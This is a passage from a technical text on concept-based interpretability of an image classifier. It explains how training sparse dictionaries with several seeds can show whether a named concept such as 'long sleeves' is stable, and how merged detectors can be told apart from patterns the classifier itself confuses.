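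An average consistency score can hide this, because two runs could both have a C²-score of 0.39 even if most of their concepts differed. A researcher could check whether a particular concept returns by training five dictionaries with different seeds, pairing their entries and testing the concept's name on all the partners. If "long sleeves" fits new images for the entry in the first run and for its partners in the other four, the name describes something that doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. If it fits only in the first run, the explanation should include the number of runs that contained the concept.

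A concept with no match in another dictionary may still be valid. A sleeve detector, for example, may respond to real sleeves, and in FaCT its contribution to the logit is still exact. But another dictionary might reconstruct the activations equally well and account for the same prediction with the garment's outline, so "the classifier recognised the sleeves" would be too strong a conclusion.

Repeated runs can also help explain an inconsistent detector, such as the hypothetical detector B, which responds to sleeves on pullovers and to front openings on coats. If larger dictionaries split it into two entries, the original dictionary probably merged two patterns that the classifier keeps apart. If it stays the same across all seeds and sizes, the classifier itself may represent the two patterns similarly. The name "long sleeves" would be wrong in both cases, but in the second it would also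 hide the fact that the classifier confuses the two patterns.
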